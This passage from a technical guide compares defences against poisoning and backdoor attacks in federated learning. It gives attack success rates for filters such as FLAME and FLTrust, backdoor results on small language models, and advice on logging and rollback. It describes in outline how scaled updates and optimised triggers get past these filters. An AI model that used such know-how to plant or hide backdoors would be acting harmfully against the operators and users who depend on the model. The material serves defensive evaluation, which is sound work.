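Results also depend on which rounds are reported. Against the edge-case attack, FoolsGold had an average attack success rate of 14.5% over the last 30 rounds, compared with 46.6% for plain averaging. But its highest rate in any round was 92.3%, compared with 50.5% for plain averaging. The highest rate matters to an operator who might release the model after any round. The choice of rounds made less difference in the FedMAST tests of Subramanian and colleagues, where the attack designed with knowledge of FedMAST had a success rate under FLAME of 32.8% over all 200 rounds and 26.2% over the last 100.

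### Attack success by condition

The table below lists attack success rates for the five kinds of filter. The last column names each row's source, and "untested" means that this source gives no rate for the filter under that condition. The spectral filter is DnC in the rows from Zhang and colleagues and RFLBAT in those from Dao and colleagues. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows from Zhang and colleagues are averages over seven attacks, with several training steps per round.

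| Condition | No defence | FoolsGold | FLAME | DeepSight | Spectral filter | FLTrust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one author per client | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | untested | untested | Rieger and colleagues |
| Weather-station traffic, similar clients | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | untested | untested | Rieger and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 81.9% | 100% | 0% | untested | untested | untested | Nguyen and colleagues |
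| MNIST, even data | 90.9% | 76.0% | 6.3% | 23.5% | 58.5% | 21.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MNIST, uneven data | 75.7% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 13.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, uneven data, all clients in each round | 55.8% | failed to run | 20.3% | failed to run | 17.7% | 45.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, uneven data, 10 of 100 clients per round, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 86.5% | 84.2% | 68.2% | 39.0% | untested | Dao and colleagues |
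| The same, trigger optimised by IBA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | untested | Dao and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, one scaled attack | 99.4% | 100% | untested | untested | untested | untested | Dao and colleagues |
| FEMNIST, one writer per client, fixed trigger | 65.2% | 98.3% | untested | untested | untested | untested | Dao and colleagues |

FLAME's results on CIFAR-10 range from 0% to 100%, and only the 0% result comes from its designers. The 20.3% result, with several attacks, and the 84.2% result, with a fixed trigger, both use uneven data with the same Dirichlet parameter and the same kind of network. They differ in the mix of attacks, the number of clients per round and the software.

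### Language models

The Reddit results for FoolsGold, FLAME and DeepSight come from an LSTM, a type of network that predates today's language models, with about 20 million parameters. They are weak evidence about models hundreds or thousands of times larger, which organisations usually fine-tune instead of training from scratch.

BackFed includes two language tasks, next-word prediction with an LSTM and sentiment analysis of tweets with ALBERT, a small transformer. Ten percent of the clients attacked for 200 rounds by scaling up their poisoned updates. The attack success rate stayed above 95%, even 200 rounds after the attack ended. ALBERT's accuracy fell by more than three percentage points when the attack began and then recovered, so monitoring accuracy would have revealed the attack only in the first few rounds. These experiments used no defence, so they don't test the filters.

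Research on federated fine-tuning is at an earlier stage. *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors in this setting underexplored, and the survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) criticises existing backdoor studies for strong assumptions about the attacker and a narrow range of experiments. The instruction-tuning test described in the first section covered Krum and a frequency-based filter.

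When fine-tuning, clients often save memory by training only small matrices added to the model, so the server receives no updates to the original parameters, including the output layer. FoolsGold and DeepSight rely on the output layer, so they would have to use other parameters, which their published thresholds were not designed for.

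## Choosing, configuring and monitoring a filter

Each filter needs something that many federated systems don't provide, so an operator can rule out most filters before comparing test results. Plain averaging is also an option. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that it was the only aggregation rule federated applications used in practice at the time.

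### Can the server see individual updates?

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but hides the individual updates. In simplified form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose honest clients 1 and 2 from Example A share the vector (50, −20, 70). They send (51, −20, 70) and (−50, 21, −70). The sum is still (1, 1, 0), but the vectors the server receives have a cosine similarity of about −1, whereas the real updates are at right angles.

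No filter that inspects updates can work on such vectors. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a secure aggregation scheme, acknowledges that hiding updates limits the server's ability to detect malicious clients. Shadow learning comes closest to an exception because its filter uses average representations instead of updates, but the server still needs to see one vector from each client. When updates are hidden, even clipping depends on clients shortening their own updates, which a malicious client can skip.

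The conflict affects real systems. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google used secure aggregation for language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, with thousands of clients per round. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty Gboard models, only two of which used secure aggregation.

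An operator who wants both privacy and a filter can run the filter on encrypted updates. In the private version of FLAME, each client splits its model into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends them to two servers run by parties that don't collude. The servers jointly compute the distances, clusters, clipping and average without either one seeing a client's model. Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with the simpler DBSCAN because building HDBSCAN's tree of links takes a lot of computation under encryption. The change hardly reduced accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 DBSCAN caught every poisoned model, which HDBSCAN did not.

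The drawback is speed. One round with 100 clients and the Reddit model took 22,082 seconds, about six hours, and encryption made some steps up to 1,000 times slower. At that rate, 3,000 rounds would take just over two years. The two servers also shared a fast local network, which two independent organisations probably wouldn't. Median-based rules would not easily solve the problem, since *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) explains that filters on whole updates are more efficient under encryption than rules that work on each coordinate.

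Protected hardware is the faster alternative. CrowdGuard uses it to inspect models, and Google has moved Gboard training into it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training examples and a server trains on them inside trusted execution environments, where the operator can't read them. The training program can be any Python code, so it could include a filter.

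In this design, clients no longer send updates, so an attacker can't scale one or tune it to pass a filter, and can only poison the examples. But phones accept only programs that appear in a public log, so an attacker could read the filter's code. Settings that the program loads while running can stay private.

### Do the same clients return?

FoolsGold sums each client's updates over many rounds, and FedMAST flags a client only after five appearances, but phones rarely take part that often. Google's old system trained a Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each. The 19.5 million contributions came from 8.5 million devices, an average of about 2.3 per device. For an English model, a device had to wait six days between contributions, and none could take part in more than eight of the first 5,000 rounds.

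FoolsGold can run on the current round alone, as it did in most of its designers' experiments, but it then loses its protection against sybils whose updates vary from round to round. A group of hospitals that all take part in every round does not have this problem.

### Are honest clients a majority in every round?

FLAME and DeepSight assume that honest clients are a majority of each round, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 20 clients at random, the chance of at least ten malicious ones is

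Σₖ₌₁₀²⁰ C(20, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.048

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of 20. Over 1,000 rounds, the server should expect about 48 such rounds, and the chance of avoiding them altogether is practically zero. In about 17 of them the attackers would have at least 11 clients, enough to form FLAME's majority cluster by themselves.

Drawing more clients solves this. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sample size that keeps malicious clients in the minority in all T rounds, except with probability q. If β is the malicious share of the population, their formula simplifies to

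n = ⌈ 2 ln(4T/q) / ln( 1 / (4β(1 − β)) ) ⌉ + 2

The last column of the table uses T = 1,000 and q = 1%.

| Malicious share of population | Chance of at least 10 in a round of 20 | Expected number of such rounds in 1,000 | Clients needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0007% | 0.007 | 28 |
| 20% | 0.26% | 2.6 | 60 |
| 30% | 4.8% | 48 | 150 |
| 40% | 24% | 245 | 634 |

The formula is somewhat cautious. With 30 malicious clients among 150 and 500 rounds of training on handwritten characters, Allouah and colleagues found that a robust averaging rule failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, whereas the formula gives a minimum of 57. An operator who can't draw enough clients should at least clip updates, which limits how much an attacker gains from controlling a round.

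The calculation also assumes that the server picks clients at random, which phone systems don't quite do. In Google's old system, devices that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. Only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed to the Japanese model, and the average across all 35.5 million was 0.55 contributions in 38 days. An attacker can keep its phones available by leaving them plugged in and on Wi-Fi. If each one contributed every six days, an attacker with 0.1% of the devices would supply about 1.1% of the updates. Google's new system removes this advantage by using all the uploads equally often.

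### Can the operator collect clean reference data?

FLTrust needs only about 100 reference examples, but they have to represent all the clients. An operator can check this before any attack by running a trial with trusted volunteers from each group of clients and comparing their trust scores. If the volunteers from one group score close to zero, the reference data don't cover that group, and the server would ignore its honest members too.

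Without reference data, the choice of filter depends on how honest clients' updates differ from one another, which the operator often knows only roughly. FoolsGold needs honest updates to be less alike than the attackers' updates, while FLAME needs them to be more alike. DeepSight needs enough clients per round to form clusters and a model with many classes.

### What each filter costs to run

FoolsGold and FLAME compare every pair of clients, so their computation grows with the square of the number of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues list the same growth for Krum and Multi-Krum. DeepSight also computes pairwise distances to cluster clients, and it runs three sets of 20,000 random inputs through every client's model. FLTrust makes one comparison per client and trains one extra model on the root data.

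| Filter | 10 clients | 6,500 clients |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold, FLAME | 45 comparisons | 21.1 million comparisons |
| DeepSight | 45 pairs and 600,000 predictions | 21.1 million pairs and 390 million predictions |
| FLTrust | 10 comparisons | 6,500 comparisons |

Spectral filters vary. DnC avoids pairwise comparisons, while SpectralKrum and FeRA need them.

These differences don't matter for ten clients, but with thousands they can determine which filter to use. DeepSight's predictions took 5.7 minutes for 100 Reddit models, so 6,500 models of that size would take about six hours without extra machines. By comparison, Google's Japanese model completed a round every 18 minutes on average.

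Memory is another constraint. A server that averages updates can add each one to a running total and delete it. FLTrust can do the same if the server computes its own update first. A server that compares pairs of updates has to keep them all until the last one arrives. For 6,500 clients and a model with 10 million parameters, the largest size that Google has trained in its new system, the updates take up about 260 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. FoolsGold needs less memory for the comparison because it compares only the output layer, but it also stores a running sum for every client that has ever taken part.

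### How many attackers are plausible?

In most of the tests described so far, 10% to 50% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, consider such shares unrealistic for phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million compromised devices. They put the practical limit at 0.1% for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for those who control the training software. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million, not counting payments to people who break into the phones and keep up with changes in the app.

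At these levels, they found that plain averaging still trained usable models, although accuracy sometimes fell substantially. On handwritten characters, it fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% poisoned their updates directly. With simple defences such as clipping, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

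This result has two limitations. It covers only untargeted attacks, and a backdoor can need far fewer malicious clients, especially in a keyboard app, where hardly anyone may type a given phrase. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that other security measures keep fake accounts out. *MPAF* (2022) accepts that attackers can compromise very few genuine clients, and proposes injecting fake ones instead. The plausible share of malicious clients therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to enrol a fake device, which no filter controls.

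Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely when the clients are organisations such as banks and hospitals, because these are bound by contracts and have professionals who maintain their software. But in a group of ten, a single compromised member makes up 10% of the clients.

### Finding honest clients that the filter rejects

Allouah and colleagues warn that removing outliers may discard minority perspectives. *LEAN* (2026), a method for federated fine-tuning, avoids this problem by assuming that all clients are honest, so it doesn't have to distinguish malicious clients from honest ones with unusual data.

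Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the harm a filter does to small groups of users. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% for a group that makes up 5% of users, overall accuracy drops by only two percentage points. The operator needs separate test data for each group that matters, such as each hospital, language or type of device, and should use it to compare the filtered model with one trained by plain averaging.

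Repeated rejection of the same clients is the other warning sign. Suppose a filter rejects four of ten clients in every round. If it picked them at random, each client would have about 20 rejections after 50 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A client with 35 rejections is more than four standard deviations above that average. The count shows that the filter treats this client differently, but not whether the client is malicious or just has unusual data. Someone has to investigate, because FedMAST's errors fell mainly on a few honest clients.

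When each phone contributes only twice, the operator can't count rejections per client, but can still compare rejection rates between languages or regions. It also helps to run a new filter in trial mode first, where the server records which updates the filter would reject but still averages every update. This gives a normal rejection rate to compare with later. Without it, an operator might mistake FLAME's usual rejections for an attack.

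### What to log and when to roll back

For each round, the server should record:

- the global model, the filter's settings and the software version;
- each client's identity, the length of its update, its score or cluster, and its final weight;
- the clipping bound and how many updates exceeded it;
- accuracy overall and for each group.

The server should delete client updates quickly because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, attacks can infer from a client's model whether a particular record was in its training data. Accuracy is worth recording in every round because a drop in accuracy may be brief, as in BackFed's test on tweets.

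A high rejection rate is a reason to investigate, but not to discard the model. The operator should roll the model back after confirming that the server accepted updates from a malicious client, or after finding a working backdoor trigger. If accuracy falls for one group and stays low, the filter may be the cause, and the operator should switch it off and retrain from a checkpoint made before the fall.

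After an attack, the server should restore the last checkpoint from before it first accepted an update from the malicious client, which may be hundreds of rounds back. It then has to repeat the later rounds without that client. Subtracting the client's updates from the current model isn't enough, because honest clients have since trained on models that included them. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues expect a server that notices a backdoor to do much the same. With FoolsGold or FedMAST, the server must also restore the client records from the same round as the checkpoint.

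Privacy rules can limit how far back an operator can restart training. In Google's new system, a program that releases a model in round 200 and fails in round 206 can restart from rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because releasing results for the same rounds twice would reveal more about the users. The uploaded examples also expire, for instance after 30 days. An operator should therefore test each model thoroughly before releasing it, since restarting from before the release would probably require a new run with fresh data.

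### Ten hospitals with known identities

Suppose ten hospitals train a model on medical scans. All of them take part in every round, so there is no sampling risk, update histories build up quickly and the amount of computation hardly matters. But their data differ, and *ProDiGy* (2025) warns that colluding attackers can exploit such differences.

The most plausible attacker is one compromised hospital, which is the case FoolsGold handles worst. FLAME needs to keep only six of the ten hospitals' updates, so it could reject four in every round, and a children's hospital might be among them each time. DeepSight would have very few models to cluster and might flag a clinic that sees mainly one disease.

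FLTrust fits better if each hospital can contribute ten labelled scans to a shared root dataset of 100. Doctors from other hospitals should check the labels, because a compromised hospital could otherwise mislabel a tenth of the dataset. If the hospitals can't share any scans, they can use CrowdGuard. Daly and colleagues describe OpenFL, an Intel system that runs the clients' training in trusted execution environments so that the server can verify the code. This prevents a hospital from altering its update directly, but not from training on false data.

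A reasonable starting point is to use clipping and plain averaging, and have the server record FLTrust scores without using them as weights. If a hospital's score stays low, the operator can call its staff, which is more reliable than an automatic verdict and takes little effort with ten hospitals. This setup alone wouldn't stop a determined attacker. If a compromised hospital could cause serious harm, the operator should use the scores as weights from the start and accept that hospitals with unusual data will have less influence on the model.

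### A phone keyboard with open enrolment

For a keyboard like Gboard, the operator's first defence is to make fake devices hard to enrol, for example by requiring phones to prove that they are genuine and unmodified. If the system uses secure aggregation, no filter described here can run. If 0.1% of devices are malicious, a round of 6,500 would include six or seven attackers. Without secure aggregation, FLAME could run but might reject well over 2,000 honest devices to catch them, and FoolsGold would have almost no history of each device's updates.

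Simple limits suit this case better. If the server clips every update to a length S, seven attackers can move the average by at most about S/1,000 in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each client can contribute was highly effective against untargeted data poisoning. In a system like Google's new one, the server can enforce both limits itself because it holds the examples and does the training.

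These limits slow a patient attacker but don't stop it. If the attackers push in the same direction for 3,000 rounds and honest training never undoes the effect, they move the model by about 3S. FLTrust could reduce that movement further at an affordable cost, with text typed by employees as its root data. The operator should first run FLTrust in the trial mode described above and compare scores by language and region.

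Before a release, Google compared its new English model with the existing one on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm, and measured typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. An operator who filters updates can run the same kind of test and break the results down by language and region to find groups whose suggestions have become worse. The test would miss a backdoor, because ordinary users rarely type the trigger.
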